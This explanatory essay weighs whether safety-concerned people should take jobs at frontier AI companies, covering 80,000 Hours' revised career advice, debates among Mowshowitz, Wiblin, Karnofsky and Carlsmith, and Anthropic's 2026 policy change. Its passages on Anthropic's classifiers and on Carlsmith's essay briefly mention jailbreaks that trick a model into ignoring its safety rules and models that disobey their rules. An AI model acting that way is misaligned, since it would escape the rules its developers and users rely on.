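# Whether safety-concerned people should work at frontier AI companies

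## The jobs in question and how career advice about them has changed

Frontier AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some people who believe that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity receive job offers from these companies. Safety-concerned people, meaning those who choose their careers to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, disagree about whether to accept such offers.

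A person worried about AI safety might accept a job at a frontier company because much of the research on making AI safe happens there, with models and computing power that outsiders cannot use. Employees also learn a great deal, are paid well, and might make the company more careful. A person might refuse because the work could bring dangerous AI sooner, or because salary, shares and colleagues could change what the employee believes. People with similar fears have moved in opposite directions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from the grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Less than a year later, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described leaving for the independent evaluator METR.

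### Three kinds of job

A safety role is a job aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Security staff guard against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Policy staff write and apply the company's rules for releasing new models.

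Capabilities work makes models more powerful, for example by training larger models on more data or improving their architecture, training methods or hardware. General business roles include product, sales, marketing, communications, fundraising, human resources and operations. These jobs can also speed up AI development, because a company that sells more and raises more money can build faster.

Some jobs fit more than one category. An operations manager who serves a safety team holds a business role with a safety purpose, and a policy employee may end up shaping the laws that govern their own employer. Both examples come from the 2023 version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers. 80,000 Hours has since rewritten the review. The nonprofit's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose cofounder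 Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The review's recommendation has always been "it's complicated", but its advice on particular jobs has become much stricter.

### The advice in 2023

Before writing the review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people with relevant knowledge whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. It chose people it knew to hold a range of views, and the eleven who replied disagreed with one another.

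The June 2023 review favoured safety roles. It described safety research and engineering as jobs whose main effect could be to reduce risk. It also said that companies often lacked staff to write and carry out good internal policies, and it expressed particular enthusiasm for information security.

80,000 Hours gave mixed advice on capabilities work. It thought advancing AI capabilities was in general "probably harmful", because doing so leaves less time to deal with the risks, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. For people early in their careers, it considered career capital (the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that let a person do more good later) more important than the direct effect of the work. It guessed that recommending potentially harmful capabilities jobs was sometimes right, but warned that it could easily change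 its mind.

The review's short list of positions to avoid consisted of technical work that makes training very large models more efficient, and marketing, commercialisation and fundraising jobs, which 80,000 Hours suspected of feeding hype. Even these were acceptable for someone who felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good, but the review did not say which companies might deserve that feeling. When a reader said the choice of company seemed important and asked for a firmer opinion, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view.

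### Mowshowitz's objection

In April 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI developments, told Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours' podcast, that the organisation's guidelines were "very wrong" (*Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*).

Mowshowitz accepted safety roles, provided that the applicant has judged the company's safety work to be legitimate and the job will not turn into capabilities work. He also thought a person could reasonably consider working at Anthropic, after investigating it independently and if ready to quit immediately when asked to do something bad. He objected to people joining OpenAI or Google DeepMind to gain career capital or influence while helping to build the technology he considers dangerous. He estimated that around 2,000 people worldwide were directly advancing the dangerous frontier, and he thought it was a very small request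 to ask worried people to get their experience anywhere else. He thought almost any other company that builds with AI would do, and he doubted that prestigious employers were worth much as credentials.

The argument applies only to people who share his view of the danger, as he said. Someone who thinks faster progress at these companies is good has no reason to act on it.

Wiblin replied that the answer was less obvious than that. Some advisers whose judgement 80,000 Hours usually trusts thought it would be insane *not* to take almost any job at a leading company. He argued that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one more capabilities worker adds only a tiny fraction to the total. If that person later moves into safety with frontier experience, they add a much larger fraction to that field.

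Mowshowitz disputed the total. He said the few teams building the next frontier model are what matter, and only some of OpenAI's employees, who then numbered fewer than 1,000, were on those teams. Wiblin then asked about a simpler case, in which OpenAI's capabilities team and its alignment team each gained one equally able person. Mowshowitz guessed that this would still be a loss, because alignment researchers at different organisations cooperate as one large pool, while the capabilities team leads the race on its own. Wiblin suspected it would be a gain, though neither was sure.

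Mowshowitz thought a plan to do capabilities work first and safety work later was worse than that trade. The person may absorb the company's culture and no longer want to switch, or may find no useful place on the safety team. One more safety researcher will also matter less once the field has grown. He thought the bargain was wrong in itself too, like working for the tobacco company Philip Morris now so as to be able to do good later. He did not rule out every job that does any harm.

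Wiblin offered the counterexample of some animal advocates who have taken ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how people in the industry think, and then used that knowledge at advocacy organisations. He did not know whether this was wise but could not dismiss it. Mowshowitz could understand going undercover to photograph abuses, but not spending years making a business more efficient while believing that it tortures animals.

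They also argued about influence. Wiblin said that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to join, the companies will be left with staff who do not worry. He added that OpenAI's employees had just shown their power by siding with Sam Altman, the chief executive, against the board that dismissed him. Mowshowitz replied that colleagues will not believe a person who calls the work a threat to humanity but does it every day. He expected stock options and enthusiastic co-workers to change the newcomer's mind first. Wiblin thought AI differs from farming here, because nobody knows how dangerous AI is and people may respond to new evidence. But he conceded that people with minority views tend to put off speaking up until they have more standing, and may never do it. He would not take such a job for influence alone.

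Another defence of capabilities work is that the supply of chips sets the pace of AI progress, so better algorithms change little in the long run. Mowshowitz gave this some weight, but asked why people who believe it work at OpenAI instead of trying to slow progress in chips. Wiblin, who disclosed that he owned shares in semiconductor companies, agreed that slower progress in chips would be welcome.

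Much of the exchange depends on predictions of how often employees' views drift and how many of those who plan to move into safety ever do. Neither man had figures on these questions.

### The advice since 2024

80,000 Hours began rewriting its review the following month. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) presented the new version in August. Koehler explained that events of the past year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs, and that it also wanted to say why it still thought some people should take them. The events were mainly at OpenAI, where Altman had returned and replaced the board, senior safety staff had resigned, and the company had used financial pressure to stop departing employees from criticising it. Koehler did not list Mowshowitz's objection among the reasons, although the new text links to the interview.

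The advice changed most for capabilities work and business roles. In 2023 the jobs to avoid were exceptions, but in 2024 Koehler advised readers to avoid "the vast majority of jobs" at these companies, saying that their main effect is to help the company succeed and speed up AI. The jobs to avoid now included design, human resources, sales and operations. The "awesome" test still allowed exceptions, but applicants now had to feel that way about the company's leadership and structures. The 2024 advice dropped the reassurance about junior capabilities roles, though Koehler still thought that junior employees have little direct impact.

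If anything, advice on safety roles became more favourable. Koehler considered some of them "probably among the highest-impact jobs out there" and thought they could reduce risk even at a company that was making the world more dangerous overall. In Koehler's view, securing a powerful model is useful whoever owns it, while the value of a communications job depends on whether the company deserves to succeed.

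The revision also compared companies. It described the concerns about OpenAI and noted that Meta, unlike the other leading companies, had not expressed worry about catastrophic risk. It cited AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety, which ranked Anthropic first at the time.

Several of these changes address Mowshowitz's criticism. The presumption against most jobs is close to his position, and the exception for a company that the applicant trusts resembles his allowance for Anthropic. The 2023 summary listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety among the advantages. The 2024 version dropped it, and Koehler wrote that wanting to influence the company "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. The 2024 version also added warnings about pay that makes it hard to leave, and its list of alternatives included AI companies that do not push the frontier forward.

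The two sides still disagreed about career capital. Koehler continued to rank frontier companies among the best places to acquire it. A footnote in the revision discussed the plan Mowshowitz had called indefensible, which was to take a somewhat harmful job now in order to do more good later. Koehler was wary of it and urged people to try hard to find another route, but would not rule it out. The footnote also quoted a survey respondent's version of the argument from proportions, that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000. Mowshowitz had already challenged this kind of calculation. Using his figure of 2,000 people, the same recruit adds three times as much, and the share is larger still within a single company's frontier team. The revision does not address that point.

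Koehler thought an employee's views were unlikely to reverse completely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. He recommended the path to people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. This leaves Mowshowitz's doubts about self-knowledge unanswered, because applicants have to judge for themselves whether they fit that description, and he advised them not to trust that judgment. A reader who commented on Koehler's text similarly complained that people would assume the warnings applied to somebody else, and suggested that it might be fairer to advise 95% of those who could get such a job not to take it.

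Koehler and Mowshowitz also disagree about what makes an employee's criticism credible. Koehler advised people to spend almost all their working time on doing the job well, because others take criticism more seriously when it comes from a high performer. Mowshowitz thinks doing a capabilities job well makes the employee's criticism unbelievable. Koehler's advice is sounder for safety staff, because their daily work does not contradict their warnings.

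The advice by type of job has not changed since. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours had added to its review a passage on OpenAI's legal struggle to end its nonprofit's direct control of the business, and new reading links, including one to Carlsmith's essay. The review still explicitly described the industry as it was in summer 2024. It also still described very powerful AI as possible within "the next few decades", although 80,000 Hours had reorganised its work in 2025 partly because it thought frontier companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence by 2030. If that shorter forecast is right, the case for career capital is weaker than the review suggests, because a person who spends three or four years acquiring it has little time left to use it.

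More recent advice is aimed at people who have already joined. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 guide, tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". In one of its three examples, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are people who left: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The OpenAI example gives somewhat more credit to influence from inside than the 2024 review did.

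### Which jobs to advertise

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and has to decide which vacancies count as safety roles. In the summer of 2024, critics in the AI safety community called on it to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. The board's manager replied that a listing does not endorse the employer. After the news about OpenAI that spring, the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's advertised jobs. The manager added that even a reckless company would want to stop its models from leaking, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. Listings for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind linked to the career review.

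This did not satisfy the critics. They expected readers who trust 80,000 Hours to take a listing as a recommendation, whatever the board's staff intended. One organiser threatened to stop referring people to 80,000 Hours until it added warning labels.

They also doubted that OpenAI's safety jobs were really safety work. One critic guessed that a job advertised as safety work had a 55% chance of having much to do with preventing an existential catastrophe, and perhaps a 25% chance of reducing that risk on balance. A defender of the listings pointed to OpenAI's recent papers on interpretability and on supervising advanced models as clear examples of safety research, and said that people hired for such work had generally not been moved off it against their will. The papers are better evidence than the critic's guesses, and they suggest that the jobs were real, but they do not settle whether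 the work reduced risk on balance. Mowshowitz's condition, that a safety role must not turn into capabilities work, is therefore hard to check from a job advertisement.

The 80,000 Hours job board has kept a restriction of this kind. A version from after the dispute limited its listings for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to "AI safety, policy & security roles only". It listed 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at each of the other two, and no more than 17 at any other employer for which it gave a number.

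## The case for joining: access to frontier models and support for a careful company

There are two main arguments for taking a job at a frontier company. The first is that some safety work requires access to models, computing power and decision-makers that only insiders have. This supports taking safety roles, even at a company that behaves badly. The second is that a careful company at the front of the field can make the whole industry safer. This could also justify capabilities and business roles, but only if the company really is careful.

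### Work that depends on frontier models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls entering the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, and soon concluding that AI would also bring serious risks. He then had to decide whether to work on AI at all. He starts from the premise that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and of the societies that govern it. Several developers can build powerful AI, so how each of them does it matters a great deal. A developer's safeguards determine whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what happens inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

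These premises show that a careful developer is better than a careless one, but not that adding another developer makes the world safer, since a new competitor may also make the others hurry. They support working in government just as well, because Amodei thinks the choices of the societies that govern AI matter too.

The case for working inside a company also depends on outsiders being unable to do the research. Holden Karnofsky, the cofounder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), discussed this possibility in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes. He worried that good alignment research would at some point require the most advanced models, which would be extremely expensive and controlled only by the major companies. He hoped that companies would work with outside researchers, but expected fears about leaked trade secrets to get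 in the way. He suggested that an independent organisation could vet the researchers and help them with security.

Some safety work can be done only by insiders. To defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. They had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the model ran the same checks. An outside researcher could design a better classifier but could do almost none of this other work. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is unsure whether this goal deserved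 all the effort it received.

Outsiders have an advantage in judging a company's safety because they are independent of it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a METR staff member said the evaluator's aims include independently reviewing companies' safety measures and finding problems the companies have missed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside reviewers to receive its reports on its models' risks with almost nothing redacted. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic asks them to publish their assessment within 30 days, and they may criticise the company as long as they keep its secrets. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that none of its models yet required such a review, but that it was already running pilots.

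This access has limits. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that outside review is compulsory only under narrow conditions and that Anthropic otherwise assesses its own work. Reviewers also work from a document and some follow-up questions, with no provision for experiments on the models. The argument from access is therefore strongest for people who would build safeguards into a company's own systems or study its unreleased models. It is weak for people who want to assess how dangerous those models are and tell the public, because an employee is not independent.

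### The successful, careful AI project

Karnofsky's 2023 post also contains an early version of the argument for supporting a careful company. He thought an AI company could "enormously improve the situation" if it was among the leaders in developing powerful AI and gave priority to reducing risk. Such a company could design tests for signs of danger and warn the world if its own models failed them. It could lobby for regulation with the credibility of a market leader. It could buy competitors, or offer them a share of its profits in return for enough control to stop them deploying dangerous systems. It could also use its own AI for safety research and for defence against other AI.

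Karnofsky compared being a "successful, careful AI project" to walking a tightrope, and admitted that the two adjectives were arguably contradictory. To succeed, a company has to be aggressive enough to stay in the lead, but being careful means spending effort on things that mostly do nothing for its technology or profits.

It may be worth taking a job that helps an AI company succeed, even though this speeds up AI, if the company is likely to deploy powerful AI more carefully than its rivals and to make wiser decisions in general. Karnofsky presented this as something a person could argue, and noted that it depends on what one thinks of the company. He called the opposing view, that people in such jobs help companies build dangerous AI before the world has prepared, "a pretty reasonable take". He also thought that a valued employee who speaks up could affect the leadership's incentives,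 but he generally advised against taking a job mainly for that purpose. 80,000 Hours reached much the same position on influence the following year.

In January 2024, Karnofsky published a shorter list of openings, *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*. It included jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but only in alignment research and preparing for dangerous capabilities. It left out general roles at AI companies, which had their own entry in 2023. This is only weak evidence that he had turned against those roles, because he was selecting jobs for people new to the subject and did not claim the list was complete.

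The change in his reasons was more important. Most of the jobs he now recommended would contribute to worldwide standards, under which tests show what a model can do and dangerous results trigger stronger protections. If nobody can make a model safe, regulators or others should stop its training or release. Company policies would be early drafts of these rules. On this view, an employee can do good at a company without wanting it to win, because the standards are meant to restrain every developer.

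### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024. There he wrote about "if-then commitments", which are promises by a company to introduce certain protections if its models reach certain capabilities. He had helped METR develop this idea in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company policy based on it. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025.

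Karnofsky has a large personal interest in Anthropic's success. He is married to its president, and disclosed in the 2024 post that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he told Rob Wiblin that the marriage was part of his reason for joining. He said that a nonprofit can offer neutrality, but that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, "and rightly so". This reason does not apply to other people, and he did not think that everyone who wants to work on AI safety should go to Anthropic.

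Karnofsky was aware that many people consider work at an AI company inherently unethical. He described three ways in which a frontier company can reduce risk:

- It can develop safety measures and make them so cheap and practical that competitors adopt them.
- It can gain recruits and other benefits from a reputation for responsibility, which puts pressure on competitors to become more responsible too.
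- It can study its own models and their use, and tell the world what it finds, whatever its competitors do.

Karnofsky had once doubted that a company could both compete and put safety first. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, though he warned that this might not last. He thought the company could do so because its attitude to safety had attracted many of its best staff, whose talent gave it some slack to devote to safety. When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition could use up that slack within a few years, Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility".

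The evidence on whether safety measures spread is mixed. Karnofsky cited the industry-wide adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. But he acknowledged that some people see it as a commercial innovation that makes AI more useful, so its adoption may be weak evidence that competitors would copy a measure that brings in no money. Safety policies are a better example. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and note that these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

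Karnofsky also rejected the idea that a careful company makes matters worse by racing. He thought that if everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous stayed away from the companies, progress would slow slightly, but other people would take the investment and much of the talent. He wanted AI to slow down, but thought such a withdrawal would do harm overall. Companies that do not believe in the risks would be pleased to see a competitor leave.

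Wiblin pointed out that in 2019 the field consisted mainly of OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders were more worried at the time, and that restraint by one might have encouraged the other to hold back too. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal would have had more effect in the past, though he still expected only a moderate slowdown. So the argument is a better defence of working at Anthropic now than of founding it in 2021, when there were fewer competitors to take its place.

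### The policy that was supposed to bind the company

In 2024, Wiblin questioned Nick Joseph, who did capabilities work training Anthropic's models and strongly supported the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy gave someone in his position a good answer to critics. He could argue that making the models more powerful would not lead the company to take unacceptable risks if it had promised to stop when it could not keep them safe.

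Wiblin doubted that the promise would hold. He told Joseph that the policy would soon require security strong enough to stop a state such as China from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic would not have such security within a couple of years, he said, and the pressure to continue would then become overwhelming. Wiblin recalled in the 2025 interview that Joseph did not reply that the company would go ahead anyway.

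On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest protections are now recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

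Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances. It will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could do two years' worth of AI progress in one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That delay lasts until the company can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race in which some developers are careless, which is the situation critics fear most.

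Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. The company added that its tests had often failed to show whether a model was dangerous. Its models had passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. That left it with a weak case for government action at a time when American politics had turned against regulation.

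Karnofsky, who led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year, gave a further reason from his experience inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

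He also denied that the policy was ever meant to make one company pause while others continued. METR's original proposal supports him, because it included an escape clause for a company whose competitors were rushing ahead. Anthropic's first version was stricter. Williams and Freund found that it allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and that Anthropic widened the exception in the second version.

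Outsiders had good reason to read the policy as a promise. One critic in the LessWrong discussion reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but said he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on a promise. A third commenter was astonished that such long replies ignored Karnofsky's financial interest and Dario Amodei's. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, but came to think that honesty about the limits was better than a promise the company would not keep.

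The revision weakens Joseph's case more than Karnofsky's. Wiblin's prediction came true within two years, and an employee doing capabilities work can no longer point to a rule that will stop the company in time. Karnofsky had told Wiblin in 2025 that anyone who trusted an AI company because of a single policy would be disappointed. He would instead show a recruit about twenty responsible things Anthropic had done and let the recruit judge them together. This makes his case harder to refute, though an applicant would also find it harder to check.

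The policy led to some safety work even before the revision. Anthropic's security team got more staff after telling the company that it could not meet the policy's requirements without them, and Karnofsky believes the jailbreak defences would have been much weaker without the policy. Since the revision, Anthropic has published a list of safety goals with target dates. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached one of them, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early. These successes required relatively little sacrifice from the company, whereas Anthropic gave up the promise to pause, which could have made it lose its place at the frontier. Karnofsky had described this conflict between success and care in 2023.

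The change began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met it. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky described it, a model that crossed the equivalent threshold would have forced a pause or slowdown. Later that month, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures keep up. Anthropic is evidently still willing to hold back, even to its own disadvantage, but an employee who hopes it will do so again has to rely on its leaders' judgement.

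### The company's effect and the employee's effect

Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that even if Anthropic or another frontier company did more harm than good, that would not settle whether a particular person should work there. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, because the useful things it was likely to do outweighed its contribution to the AI race, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He thought the AI industry would look worse without Anthropic, but added that a fair comparison must also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

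Carlsmith himself raised the main objection, that an employee should expect, as a first approximation, to multiply whatever the institution is already doing, including any harm. He replied that one person's work can push in a different direction from the company's, and can do enough good to outweigh the help it gives to the rest of the business. Whether it does has to be judged case by case, with allowance for bias. He also raised the separate question of whether it is permissible to work for a harmful institution even when the results are good. He did not try to resolve this in general, and relied on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knew were right to do safety work at AI companies, including companies he thought much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

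An intuition about friends and future colleagues is not strong evidence, but Carlsmith's reply is sound for some jobs. An alignment researcher who publishes methods that every developer can use has a very different effect from the company as a whole, so the argument from access can hold for that researcher even if the company is harmful. An engineer who makes the next model more powerful is doing the company's main work, so the case for taking that job still depends on the company being good for the world.

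Carlsmith also considered the objection that his own work on Claude's character hardly matters. On this view, a rule against taking over the world is easy to write, and most of the danger may come from models that disobey their rules, which better rules will not prevent. He gave this some weight, but he thought that a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, and that there would be many unclear cases between obedience and defiance.

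He joined despite putting the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and believing that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not yet allow any of them to build superintelligence. He supported global restraint, and argued that people inside could contribute to it by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he was wary of any plan that depended on Anthropic doing such things if they would severely damage its business.

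Much of his remaining doubt was about whether he could do more good elsewhere. So many safety-concerned people already worked at Anthropic that another might be more useful at a nonprofit, in government or at a different AI company. He decided that his particular job was worth trying, and expected that if he left, it would most likely be because he had found something better to do.

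## How the work may speed up AI development

An employee of a frontier company can speed up the development of very powerful AI in three ways. Capabilities work does so directly. Safety research can do so as a side effect, by making models more useful and easier to sell. Any employee may also help the company succeed, which pushes its rivals to move faster.

### What one more capabilities worker adds

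An anonymous respondent in *Anonymous advice*, a collection of survey replies that 80,000 Hours published in October 2022, argued that a few extra people who worry about AI would not boost capabilities work much because it already attracts billions of dollars. The respondent estimated that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field, based on the number of NeurIPS authors in 2021.

To convert this fraction into time, suppose that *N* people contribute equally to a path that takes *T* years. A newcomer who joins for the whole path and contributes as much as anyone else shortens it by about *T*/*N*. With 6,000 people and ten years, that is about 0.6 days, or 15 hours. With 300 key contributors and five years, it is about 6 days.

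Both results are illustrations rather than forecasts. The second is ten times the first only because it is based on a smaller group and a shorter path. Another respondent gave a reason to use the smaller group, writing that top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress".

The calculation leaves out several factors that would lower the result. Chips may limit progress more than people do, researchers may duplicate one another's work, and few people stay in a job for the whole period. It also leaves out factors that would raise the result. A researcher may have an unusually good idea, or rivals may copy the work or spend more in response. AI systems also do part of the research now, so headcount is a worse measure of progress than it was in 2021.

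The calculation also assumes that the newcomer is the only person making this choice. If sixty people reasoned the same way and joined the 300, the five-year path would end ten months sooner by the same arithmetic. The respondent excluded large actors, such as major labs and funders, from the argument, and an organisation that advises many people should arguably be excluded too.

Respondents disagreed about how much harm a day of acceleration does. One did not think that faster progress now would reduce safety much, compared with the benefit of having safety-concerned people in good positions later. Another said that some safety problems may take many years to solve, however many people are hired to work on them. They imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI (artificial general intelligence) to study, and 10 years with it, in a world that can survive for 5 years after AGI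 arrives. If progress is steady, those 5 years are enough to solve half the problem. Humanity then needs 10 years before AGI arrives to solve the other half, and each day of acceleration takes away some of that time.

How much capabilities work speeds up AI development also depends on the type of work. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data sped up progress the most, and that fine-tuning and building applications did less, although good products attract investment that pays for further research. A month later, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning after the main training run. Applicants therefore have less reason to assume that work on later stages of training is relatively harmless.

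### Whether someone else would do the job

A person who declines a capabilities job at an AI company may change little, because many people apply and someone else will do the work. This is the argument from replaceability. If the next candidate would have done nine-tenths as much, the six days in the second illustration shrink to about 0.6 days.

80,000 Hours considers the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the work anyway, weak. Hiring is imperfect, but a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case an extra person adds to the total work done. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves,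 even if the work will happen anyway.

A person who discounts the harm of a capabilities job because someone else would do it should discount the good done in a safety job for the same reason. The replaceability argument favours joining only if the applicant would be unusually hard to replace in the useful parts of the work and easy to replace in the harmful parts.

Another defence of capabilities work is that slowing down now could make later progress more sudden. If researchers hold back while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, they will be able to use much more of it once they resume, a situation 80,000 Hours calls a hardware overhang. AI might then pass quickly through the stage at which models resemble dangerous ones but are still safe to study, leaving less time for research and for society to adapt. One survey respondent similarly argued that spending more on large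 models now could slow the growth of spending around the time AGI arrives.

The overhang argument depends on computing power growing whether or not AI companies push ahead. Remmelt, an Effective Altruism Forum user, doubted this in a 2024 debate, pointing out that the companies were buying so many AI chips that they had caused a shortage, which encourages manufacturers to make more. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI had used a version of the argument to justify developing AI quickly while its chief executive was pursuing large ventures to increase the supply of chips. The argument is a sound warning against slowing research without slowing chip production, but it does little to justify capabilities work at a company that is also paying for the chips.

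### Safety research that improves products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of spillover, in which safety research increases capability or commercial value as a side effect. People compare several answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. The method makes a model follow people's wishes more closely, which also makes it a better product.

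Paul Christiano worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and was first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he considered whether this work had done more harm than good and concluded that he still stood behind it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* (2023) recounts that he saw RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. But he did not think RLHF research was automatically beneficial, and he warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

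Christiano estimated that RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue at the time. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from the earlier model GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

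A commenter in the same discussion replied that others would have developed RLHF anyway. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The commenter thought he would have developed RLHF "or something else equally good" without the earlier safety research. This is a better replaceability argument than the general claim that many people apply for jobs, because the commenter identified who would have done the work and why. The commenter was more troubled by a different criticism, that most follow-up research had not worked well with GPT-3. If that is right, starting early may have benefited safety less than supporters hoped.

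There is some evidence that RLHF made models much more useful. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to OpenAI's first major RLHF system, noted that InstructGPT performed as well as a model with about 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This does not refute Christiano, because it does not show how much of the gain imitation alone would have achieved. The $10 billion figure is only a guess, and it counts the effect of a whole product. The size of the spillover is therefore very uncertain, but RLHF clearly shows that the same work can help with alignment and improve a company's products.

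80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too wary of safety work that might speed up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides.

### The case against safety jobs at frontier companies

Some critics reject even safety roles. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gave four reasons not to do this work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic:

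- Safety researchers cannot catch up with engineers who keep making models larger and connecting them to more systems.
- Their work helps capabilities, because alignment techniques make better products and research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them.
- Under competitive pressure, managers can move safety staff to work they never agreed to do.
- A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

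Derek Shiller asked in reply whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. He thought safety researchers could be useful even in a mostly ceremonial role, since they would learn what was happening, talk to capabilities researchers every day, and be able to expose reckless behaviour. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux, and thought the presence of safety employees might be good overall if some of them exposed bad engineering practices, but saw little sign that they would.

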